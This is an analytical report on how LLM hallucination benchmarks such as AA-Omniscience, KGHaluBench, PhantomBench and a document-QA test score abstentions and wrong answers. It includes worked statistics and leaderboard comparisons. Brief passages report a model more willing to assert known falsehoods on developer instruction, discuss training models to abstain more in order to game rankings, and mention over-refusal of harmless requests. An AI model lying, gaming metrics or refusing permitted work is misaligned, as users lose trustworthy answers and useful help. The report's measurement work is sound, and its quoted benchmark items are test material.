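Each model goes through the questions once. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found that the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. They don't give the unit, but if they used a scale from −1 to 1, 0.005 corresponds to half a point on the published scale. This covers only variation between runs on the same questions. A different set of 6,000 questions would change the scores more. For a model that gets about a third of the questions right and a third wrong, the standard error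 from the choice of questions is about one point.

### Formulas and launch results

The net score is correct minus wrong answers per hundred questions, and the hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Both formulas treat a partly correct answer like an abstention, so marking a correct answer down to partly correct lowers the hallucination rate. In the invented run with 400 correct answers, 300 wrong ones and 300 abstentions, if a stricter grader marks 50 of the correct answers down to partly correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 35%, but the hallucination rate improves from 50% to 46%.

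Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not correct gives the overall error rate:

overall error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The net score is accuracy minus this number. So a reader who knows any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score can work out the third and how many wrong answers the model gave.

Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested at launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had a net score above zero. The table shows two of these and two others. The accuracies and hallucination rates come from the paper and the launch announcement. The overall error rates and the last two net scores are calculated.

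| | Claude 4.1 Opus | Grok 4 | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36% | 39% | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | 64% | 81% | 26% |
| Overall error rate | 31% | 39% | 49% | 22% |
| Net score | +4.8 | just above 0 | −10 | −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. The "high" setting makes GPT-5 reason for longer before it answers. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly but ranked first because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

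A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth, but Jackson and colleagues note that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. By the formula in the previous section, a model would then gain on average by answering whenever its chance of being right was above 33%, rather than 50%, so it would benefit from some guesses that are more likely wrong than right.

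Rankings also vary by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller version, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall.

### Version 1.1

Models improved enough within a year for Artificial Analysis to replace much of the test in October 2026. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a new set of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions, corrected some faulty ones, and switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. The company warns that the new scores are not comparable with those from version 1.

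Most models score lower on the new version, but under these formulas a model's score can fall even if its behaviour is unchanged. Suppose the designers remove 200 of the 400 questions that the model got right in the invented run. Its accuracy drops from 40% to 25% and its net score from +10 to −12.5. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because that calculation excludes correct answers. Replacing questions the model got wrong or declined can still change the rate, as can a new grader.

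Artificial Analysis again published some of the questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. A researcher can therefore use the public questions to get a good estimate of a model's overall score. The correlation is weaker evidence that the private questions independently confirm the public results, because the company may have picked public questions on which scores would match the full set, as Jackson and colleagues did for version 1. The comparison also dates from the launch, before developers had much chance to train on the public questions. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it was trained on the answers.

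On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). The gap between the two Claude models is small, given that the standard error of Fable 5.1's score on 3,000 questions is about 1.5 points. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%).

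A different model leads on each measure. Most of the values that the rankings omit can be worked out from the formulas. In this table, values marked "about" or given as limits are calculated from the rounded scores. The limits for Argon follow from its ranking below the top three on net score.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 | at most 46 |
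| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% | at most about 49% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% | 4% |
| Overall error rate | about 5% | about 22% | about 2–4% |
| Abstentions and partly correct answers | about 37% | about 10% | at least about 49% |

Fable 5.1 answers nearly everything, while Argon leaves about half of the questions or more without a full answer. Per hundred questions, Carbon gets about nine fewer right than Fable 5.1 but also about 17 fewer wrong. Carbon's lead therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and Fable 5.1 would rank above Carbon if that penalty were less than about half a point.

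News reports can misreport these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Carbon, but on the company's own leaderboard that is Argon's rate, and Carbon's is 11%. The article also describes the figure as the rate at which the model hallucinates on factual questions, although the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

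### What developers report

Developers publish some of these quantities in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, covers SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard. For 100Q-Hard, a chart shows the shares of correct, unsure and incorrect replies, and the main measure is the net score. Mythos Preview's replies were 60.1% correct, 12.9% unsure and 27% incorrect, which gives a net score of +33 and a hallucination rate of 68%. Because the chart includes the unsure replies, readers can calculate other measures from it.

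Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. If the two models know about the same amount, the additional answers were right a little less than half the time. This would be expected if the criterion had dropped slightly below the best value for a penalty of 1, though a change in sensitivity could also have contributed. In the same card's separate treatment of honesty under pressure, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a developer instructs it to and the harm seems low. Abstention counts don't measure this behavior, which is lying as MASK defines it.

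OpenAI has also used measures based on ordinary conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8%, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. Aigazine describes this as a drop of 30 to 40 percent, but GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures. GPT-5.2's two rates were 27% and 21% lower than GPT-5's.

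Neither of these figures shows how often the model abstained. A model can reduce its share of responses with an error by knowing more, abstaining more, or making fewer claims in each response. The figures are also far lower than the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, partly because most conversations don't involve questions selected for their difficulty. OpenAI also divides by all claims or all responses, including the correct ones, which Artificial Analysis leaves out.

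System cards also report how often a model declines to help for safety reasons, which is easy to confuse with abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, compares how well Astra and earlier models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. A model that declines too many harmless requests has a problem with its safety training, which may have nothing to do with what it knows. The card also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because OpenAI changes its datasets and graders over time.

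### What the abstentions leave open

AA-Omniscience tests each model under one instruction on one set of questions. Its net score measures how well the model did under those conditions, with each wrong answer canceling out a right one. Even with all the counts published, the results don't show how the model would respond to a stricter instruction or to none, or how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

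For some comparisons, this matters less than one might expect. The table below gives the sensitivity, d′, of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 under different assumptions about the questions they declined. The values are rough because they use the rounded figures above and treat partly correct answers as abstentions.

| Share of declined questions the model would have got right | d′ of Gemini 4 Carbon | d′ of Claude Fable 5.1 |
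|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.7 | −0.1 |

If the share is the same for both models, Carbon is better at separating known from unknown questions in every row. Fable 5.1 is better only if Carbon would have got a much larger share of its declined questions right, say 80% against 20%. Carbon would then know the answers to 88% of all questions and Fable 5.1 to 70%. That seems unlikely because Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but accuracy is a poor guide to how much a cautious model knows. Artificial Analysis could rule it out only by asking both models the declined questions again and requiring an answer.

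## What goes wrong when models are ranked by how they act when they are wrong

The hallucination rate leaves out a model's correct answers, so a model ranked by it can come near the top even when its answers are no more reliable than those of a model near the bottom.

### A lower rate without more reliable answers

Two models can have very different hallucination rates even when their answers are about equally likely to be right. When Jackson and colleagues released AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 (high) had one of 81%. Per hundred questions, Haiku gave 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones, so 42% of its answers were right. GPT-5 gave 39 right and 49 wrong, so 44% of its answers were right.

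GPT-5's answers were thus slightly more reliable than Haiku's, even though its hallucination rate was three times as high. The rates differ so much because Haiku abstained on most questions, while GPT-5 answered nearly nine in ten. Someone who asks both models every question will get less than half as many false answers from Haiku as from GPT-5, but also less than half as many true ones. A model's hallucination rate doesn't help someone decide whether to believe an answer it has given.

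These calculations leave out partly correct answers, so they slightly overstate Haiku's precision. Every model at launch attempted at least 42% of the questions, but Haiku's right and wrong answers cover only 38% of them, so its answers to at least another 4% must have been partly correct. Counting these answers as not right lowers Haiku's precision to 38% or less.

Results for models from 2026 are more mixed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, and a hallucination rate of 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis lists a net score of 33 for the Gemini model, which implies an accuracy of about 55%. In September 2026, the leaderboard for the first version of the test by Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy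 of 67% and a net score of 43. The other values below are calculated.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 55% | 57% | 67% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 86% | about 73% |
| Overall error rate | about 22% | about 37% | about 24% |
| Precision of answers | about 71% | about 61% | about 74% |
| Net score | 33 | about 20 | 43 |

Between Gemini and GPT-5.5 there is no reversal, because the more cautious model also gave more reliable answers. Between Gemini and Fable 5.1 there is one. Fable's hallucination rate is about 23 points higher, yet a larger share of its answers was right. Per hundred questions, it gave about 12 more right answers than Gemini and only about 2 more wrong ones. (Artificial Analysis changed the grading model between these two results, so small differences may not mean much.)

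The rate is easy to misread. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reports that the model gave 1.51 wrong answers for every correct one. That number appears to be 86 divided by 57, but 86 is a percentage of the missed questions and 57 is a percentage of all questions. The model answered about 37% of all questions wrong, so the correct figure is about 37 divided by 57, or 0.65.

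The Italian site Money.it explained the hallucination rate more or less correctly, but concluded that leading models aren't improving and are only becoming more confident when wrong. The figures from Artificial Analysis don't support this. GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Its hallucination rate also fell slightly.

### Each model has its own set of missed questions

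The hallucination rate has another problem, even for readers who understand the formula. Each model's rate covers only the questions that model missed, so ranking models by this rate compares them on different questions.

Some questions are plainly obscure. One example that Jackson and colleagues give their grading model is a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for a guess and may well abstain. Other questions are misleading because they readily suggest a wrong answer. The question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment is probably misleading in this way, since Carl Ginet thought of it but Alvin Goldman made it famous.

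Suppose three models take a test with 100 easy questions, 100 obscure ones and 100 misleading ones. When any of them doesn't know an answer, it abstains 90% of the time if the question is obscure and gives a wrong answer 90% of the time if the question is misleading. Model D knows the answers to only the easy questions, Model E to the easy and obscure questions, and Model F to the easy and misleading questions.

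| | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers, obscure questions | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong answers, misleading questions | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Precision of answers | 50% | 69% | 95% |

Model E knows everything Model D knows and more. It also gives fewer wrong answers, and it acts the same as D on every question they both miss. But its hallucination rate is 90%, compared with D's 50%, because learning the answers to the obscure questions removed questions on which it used to abstain. Model F learned as many answers as E, but to the misleading questions, and its rate fell to 10%. Neither change comes from a difference in how the models act when they don't know something.

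Hospital death rates raise a similar difficulty, since a hospital that treats sicker patients may lose more of them however good its care is. Statisticians can adjust for the patients' condition, but a leaderboard that reports only totals doesn't give enough information for a similar adjustment. For example, we can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's 86% comes from a readiness to guess and how much from having learned the answers to questions on which it would otherwise have abstained. High accuracy doesn't always bring a high rate, since Gemini 4 Carbon has an accuracy of about 59% and a rate of 11% on version 1.1.

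As accuracy rises, the hallucination rate is also calculated from fewer questions. Fable 5.1 missed about 960 of the 3,000 questions in version 1.1, which gives its rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. A model with 95% accuracy would miss only 150. If its hallucination rate were 50%, the standard error would be about 4 points, and two such models would have to differ by more than 11 points before we could be reasonably sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

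### The model that hardly ever answers

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible score. On the September 2026 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, and the next two models had rates of 12% and 13%. MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters, and accuracy tends to rise with a model's size, so this model probably knew few of the answers and abstained on nearly all the questions.

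A model with a hallucination rate of 1% gives wrong answers to at most 1% of all questions, so its net score can't be lower than −1. That was a good score at the launch in 2025, when a score of zero would have taken fourth place among 36 models. By September 2026 the leaders had net scores of 43 and 44, far above the zero that a model gets by never answering. On hallucination rate, a model that never answers will always come first or tie for first, however good its competitors are.

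Other indices also reward a model that always abstains. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about people, companies, paintings and other subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A model earns one point for each correct fact, or one point for abstaining from the question, so a model that always abstained would earn a third of the points. With questions of average difficulty, it would rank ahead of six of the 25 models, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

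Partial credit for abstaining is defensible, since a model that says it doesn't recognize a painting is more helpful than one that invents a painter. But this credit can make up most of a model's score. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and its abstentions work out to nearly two-thirds of its points. Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining this often severely limits a model's usefulness. They would prefer an abstention that also tells users where to find reliable information.

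### Effects of the questions, the prompt and the grader

Designers of hard tests usually discard questions that existing models answer correctly, as was done for SimpleQA. This favours misleading questions over obscure ones, because models tend to abstain on the obscure ones.

Suppose the designers in the invented case give the test to Model D and keep only the questions it answers wrongly. They keep 10 obscure questions and 90 misleading ones. If Model D then takes the shorter test and again answers 10% of the obscure questions and 90% of the misleading ones, it gives 82 wrong answers to 100 questions. Its hallucination rate has risen from 50% to 82% with no change in its behaviour. The rate would rise less for a model that finds different questions misleading, so the filter can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

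Jackson and colleagues reduced the risk to any one model by trying their questions on models from many companies. But if their filter treated a wrong answer as stronger evidence of difficulty than an abstention, the questions would still be biased towards ones that mislead models in general. They don't specify whether it did.

Which questions a model misses also depends on the prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and changed only things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat got about 35% right whatever the order, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But its choice changed between at least two orders on 61% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy but changed its choice on only 31%.

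The number of questions a model gets wrong can therefore stay stable even when many of the questions themselves change. How many change depends on the question set. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the largest model of each family changed its choice on only 17% to 23% of the questions, so most of its errors were the same each time. The percentages also depend on how many prompt variants the researchers try, because a question counts as changed if any two prompts lead to different choices.

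This is good evidence that a single prompt is a poor measure of how a model handles individual questions, but weaker evidence about current leaderboards. The models date from 2021 to 2024, and they had to pick one of the listed options, so the experiment couldn't show how often a change of wording turns an answer into an abstention. The instruction about when to abstain probably affects that more than the order of anything in the prompt, since it directly affects the criterion for answering.

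The grader can also make errors. Robertson and colleagues first check automatically whether a reply describes the right subject, and then whether each fact is correct. The first check agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the second 88%. Errors that affect all models equally mostly make the differences between them harder to see, but the ranking can change if the grader judges one model's style of writing less accurately than another's.

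Even careful grading instructions can contain contradictions. Jackson and colleagues require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. A few lines later, they give an example in which "1.75" counts as correct for a person's height of 1.73 metres. The example is meant to show that a reply can leave out the unit, but it might also lead a grading model to accept small numerical errors.

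In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience. It reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, changed by less than a point, and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. This is only weak evidence that hallucination rates stayed about the same, because the hallucination rate has a weight of 5% in the current version of the index. A 20-point change in a model's hallucination rate would move the index by one point.

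Faulty reference answers do more harm as models improve, and can make a very knowledgeable model look more reckless than it is. Suppose one reference answer in fifty is wrong, and a model gives a wrong answer to exactly half of the questions it doesn't know. If it knows 30% of the answers, its measured hallucination rate is 50.4%, close to the true 50%. If it knows 95%, the measured rate is 64%. Out of 1,000 questions, it misses 50 and gives 25 wrong answers, but the grader also marks 19 of its correct answers wrong, which makes 44 apparent errors among 69 apparent misses.

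### Luck, settings and training

When a model guesses correctly, the answer counts as knowledge and the question drops out of the hallucination rate. Ganesh and colleagues counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen prompts produced the same choice at least 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models were typically 25% to 30% accurate but consistently correct on only 15% to 20% of the questions, so much of their accuracy depended on the prompt.

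Guesses succeed less often on open questions, so the distortion is smaller. If a model knows 400 of 1,000 answers, guesses on half of the other 600 and abstains on the rest, its hallucination rate is 50% when no guess succeeds and 47% when one in ten does. With four answer options and one guess in four succeeding, the rate would be 43%. A model that guesses well therefore gets a somewhat lower hallucination rate than one that guesses badly, even if both guess equally often.

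A model's rank may also depend on which settings the testers ran. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5 separately by how much it reasons before answering, with an accuracy of 57% at the "xhigh" setting and 56% at "high". In September, GPT-6 Astra took both first and third place on net score, with 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh". The standard error is about one point, so this difference doesn't show that more reasoning made Astra worse.

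Some Claude entries also name a fallback model, such as Opus 4.8 for Claude Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions, the entry's score partly measures Opus 4.8.

A technical failure can be scored as if the model had declined to answer, because the grading instructions count an empty reply as "not attempted". When a company's safety filter blocks a question about toxicology, for example, the model's accuracy may fall, but its hallucination rate improves. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand, and considers the effect of blocked questions immaterial.

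Once customers choose models by hallucination rate, developers have a reason to lower it, and the easiest way is to train the model to abstain more often. Keeping the test questions secret protects against memorized answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training for abstention, because they can do that with any set of hard questions.

The leaderboards don't show whether this has happened. In spring 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 4% on the new version of the test. The drop could come from better judgement about what the model knows, a higher criterion, or the change of questions. Argon left about half or more of the questions without a full answer, which fits a high criterion, but a model with excellent judgement that knew only half the answers would do the same.

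### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to report two numbers, and Artificial Analysis shows accuracy, hallucination rate and net score on one page. Combining the numbers into a single score brings the difficulties back. According to Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that abstains on every question gets the full 5 points for the second part.

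With these weights, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose it answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 210 incorrectly, and abstains on 90. Its hallucination rate is 70%, because it gave wrong answers to 210 of the 300 questions it didn't get right. It earns 7 points for accuracy and 1.5 for its hallucination rate, or 8.5 in total. Now suppose it also correctly answers 30 of the questions it had declined. It earns 7.3 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 78%, because the same 210 wrong answers are now out of 270 questions. It earns only 1.1 points for that rate, and its total falls to 8.4.

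Accuracy and the overall error rate make a better pair, because both are shares of all questions and so have the same denominator for every model. If one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it is better on that test whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 beats GPT-5.5 in this way. If a model gives more of both, dividing the extra right answers by the extra wrong ones gives the penalty at which the two models tie. GPT-5 (high) gave 23 more right answers per hundred than Haiku and 28 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty is less than about 0.8 points. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only if the penalty is less than about 0.1 points. Readers can then compare the models using whatever penalty they think is right.

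This pair doesn't isolate how a model acts when it lacks an answer, which the hallucination rate is meant to do. One way to isolate it is to compare two models only on the questions both miss. This works perfectly in the invented case because Models D and E both give wrong answers to 90% of the misleading questions. The comparison requires results for each question, not just totals, but anyone can run models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published.

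Comparing models only on questions they all missed may leave few questions. On version 1.1, Carbon missed about 41% of the 3,000 questions and Fable 5.1 about 32%, so they would share about 390 misses if their misses were unrelated. With many models, there may be hardly any questions that all of them missed. Comparing models in pairs uses a different set of questions for each pair, so the results may not give a single ranking. A question that a model declined also counts as missed, even if the model could have answered it.

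Another approach is to adjust for the difficulty of the questions. Robertson and colleagues give each question a difficulty between 0 and 1, calculated as

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − P)))

Here P measures how well known the subject is, using page views, links and similar statistics. C measures how hard the three requested facts usually are for models, and α sets how steeply difficulty rises. A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by the average difficulty of its questions and divided by the average difficulty over all tests. This corrects for some models drawing harder questions than others by chance. With 1,500 questions per model, the draws are so similar that the correction hardly changes the score for models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

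The adjustment changes accuracy but not the hallucination rates. A tester could extend it by sorting the questions into groups and averaging each model's hallucination rates across the groups, with the same weights for every model. But Model E missed no obscure questions, so it would have no hallucination rate for that group. The groups would also have to reflect how tempting the wrong answers are. Grouping questions by how well known their subjects are wouldn't do this, because an obscure question and a misleading one may be about equally famous people.

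The last option is to compare models that know about the same amount. Robertson and colleagues' results include several pairs that look suitable. The first row of this table gives the share of replies that matched a description of the right subject, and the last row covers only those replies. The second pair's values in the first two rows are calculated.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-72B |
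|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the right subject | 38.8% | 38.8% | about 44% | about 44% |
| Failed to describe it (hallucinated) | 30.0% | 58.7% | about 7% | about 53% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 3.3% |
| Requested facts wrong or missing | 52% | 52% | 33% | 48% |

Robertson and colleagues infer from the first row that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B have equally broad knowledge, and that Llama hallucinated less because it abstained more. By this report's definition, the hallucination rates would be 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. Their own definition excludes abstentions from the denominator, which gives 44% and 60%. The last row supports the inference that the models' knowledge is equally broad, since they also got about the same share of the details right.

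Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B match equally well on the first row, but they probably don't know equally much. Sonnet did much better on the details, though this may be partly because it declined the harder subjects. More importantly, it declined half of the questions, and the first row doesn't count subjects it could have described but didn't. The same doubt applies to the first pair. If Llama would have described the right subject in a fifth of the cases it declined, it knew about 45% of the subjects and Gemma about 39%.

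Matching models on the answers they chose to give therefore underestimates what the more cautious model knows. To match them on knowledge, a tester has to make both models answer every question, as Pan and colleagues do with a measure called the Refusal Index.

### What the rate adds to accuracy

The argument for the hallucination rate is that accuracy doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, which matters to users. OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA illustrated this. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview likewise differ by about 2 points in accuracy but by 36 points in hallucination rate, and Gemini gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Models with similar accuracy miss a similar number of questions, so a large gap in their hallucination rates means a large gap in wrong answers. The gap may still partly reflect which questions each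 model missed.

The rate also helps in judging models used with a search tool. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may work well in such systems even though they can answer few questions on their own, because a model that detects gaps in its knowledge can send those questions to search. Of every hundred questions, Haiku would have sent about 58 to search and given the user 22 wrong answers, while GPT-5 (high) would have sent at most 12 and given 49 wrong answers. For a developer who can search cheaply, Haiku might therefore be the better choice despite its accuracy of 16%. That conclusion depends on the questions, and Jackson and colleagues caution that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold on an easier or harder test. On easier questions, Haiku might be able to answer most of them correctly, and the unnecessary searches caused by its readiness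 to abstain could then outweigh the errors avoided.

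## Tests with questions that have no answer

Leaderboard questions have answers, so when a model declines one, the result doesn't show whether it could have answered. A tester can avoid this problem by asking about something that doesn't exist. If there was never a "Battle for Wagner", any date a model gives for it is made up, and the tester doesn't need a reference answer or an estimate of what the model knows.

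This design also makes models easier to compare. No model can get any of the questions right, so every model's hallucination rate covers the same questions. The rate is the share of questions the model answered. But such a test includes no known questions, so it fills in only the bottom row of the four-cell table.

### Invented terms and names

"Battle for Wagner" comes from *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), the largest collection of this kind. Jung and Gonen built it from real terms and names. To invent a term, they replaced half the words of a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", which blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent a name, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word from the same category. They then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words)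 of web pages, books, code and academic papers, and discarded every invented term or name that appeared there. This left 62,411.

The researchers asked whether each nonexistent thing existed, what it meant, and what date and place were associated with it. A language model classified each reply as abstaining or not. Replies saying that the thing doesn't exist counted as abstentions, even though that is the correct answer to the first question.

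Six small open models answered all the questions. The table gives the share of replies that treated the invented thing as real. The last column, calculated from the published rates, covers all four kinds of question.

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | All four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 17% |
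| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 25% |

On average, the models fabricated answers about twice as often when asked what an invented term meant as when asked whether it existed. Gemma 3 raises both averages, but the ratio is about the same without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that took a shorter version of the test, said that 3% of the invented terms existed and made up meanings for 35%.

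Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the thing it asks about is real. This can't be the whole explanation, because questions about dates and places presuppose this too, yet Llama 3.1 gave a date for only 1% of the inventions while accepting 10% of them as real. Jung and Gonen also note that a meaning may be easier to make up than a date, because many different answers would sound acceptable.

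Some of the invented terms have meanings that a reader could guess. In "levamisole dermatitis", for example, levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin. The judge was supposed to accept such a guess as an abstention if the model expressed enough doubt, but a model that left out the doubt would count as fabricating. Guessing a meaning without expressing doubt is a milder fault than inventing the year of a battle, so the date and place questions are a cleaner test than the question about meaning, even though they produced lower rates.

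Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions and found that 11 still made false or invented claims about related subjects. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", for example, Qwen 3 replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then claimed that a Delta plane was grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near the Atlanta airport.

### Why invented items need real ones beside them

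A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score on a test that contained only invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about real ones that appear at least 500 times in their text collection. Most models abstained more often on the invented ones. But the three models with the lowest fabrication rates in the table, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, also tended to abstain more on the real ones than the other models did. So some of their success seems to come from a high threshold for answering rather than from recognizing what was invented.

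Model C from the signal detection example would beat Models A and B on a test that asked only about invented things, if it treated those questions like others it doesn't know the answer to. The test would need questions about real things to show that Model C also withholds most of the answers it knows.

The real items have to resemble the invented ones in style and subject. Otherwise a model may be able to spot the inventions by their clumsy wording, without using any knowledge of whether the things exist. Some of the names in PhantomBench are clumsy, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships". Two people rated a sample of 60 names on a five-point scale. The invented names averaged 3.7 for plausibility and the rare real ones 4.3. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but so small a sample could easily miss a real difference. The invented names were significantly less specific.

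The questions also have to make sense for the real items. When models abstained on common real concepts, it was often because the concept had no particular date or place. The abstention rate on common concepts therefore somewhat overstates how often these models refuse questions they could answer.

### Questions about things missing from a document

Matched questions are easier to write when a model has to answer from documents, because a tester who writes the documents decides what they contain. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used a program to turn a database of made-up facts into documents with fixed templates. Some questions were about a fact in a document. Others were about an entity that appeared nowhere in the collection, or a detail missing from a particular document. A program could mark every answer against the database, without a human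 or a language model as judge.

Here, "unknown" means that the documents don't contain the answer, so the results concern reading rather than memory. Roig, of the AI company Kamiwaza, tested 35 open models with 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 words. When asked about something missing from the documents, the models made up an answer between 1.2% of the time (GLM 4.5) and 78% of the time (Granite 4.0 H Tiny), with a median of about 25%. These rates somewhat understate the problem, because Roig ran each model at four levels of randomness and kept its lowest rate. They also combine questions about missing entities with questions about missing details, and models may make up answers to one kind more often than the other.

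The better models also answered questions about facts that were in the documents, so they weren't avoiding fabrication just by declining everything. GLM 4.5 Air found 91% of those facts and fabricated answers to 3% of the questions about missing facts. Llama 3.1 70B found 90% but fabricated answers to 50%. The two models would have scored about the same on a reading comprehension test with only answerable questions.

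Models generally fabricated more when the documents were longer. Roig also tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and all 11 fabricated more than at 32,000, with their median rate rising from 23% to 41%. The rate rose from 7% to 10% for Qwen3 Next 80B, but from 7% to 70% for GLM 4.6. At 128,000 tokens, 19 of 26 models fabricated more than at 32,000 and seven fabricated less.

Roig reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This is true of the 11 models tested at that length, but they didn't include GLM 4.5 or three of the other models with the lowest rates at 128,000 tokens. Comparing the lowest rate at each length therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of testing different models. Comparing the same 11 models across lengths avoids this.

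Roig also concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. The Llama 3.1 results suggest that size is a poor predictor, since fabrication rates were 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. But family isn't a dependable predictor either, because rates among Alibaba's Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%. Roig drew the conclusion from comparing the listed rates and didn't fit a statistical model to separate the effects of family and size.

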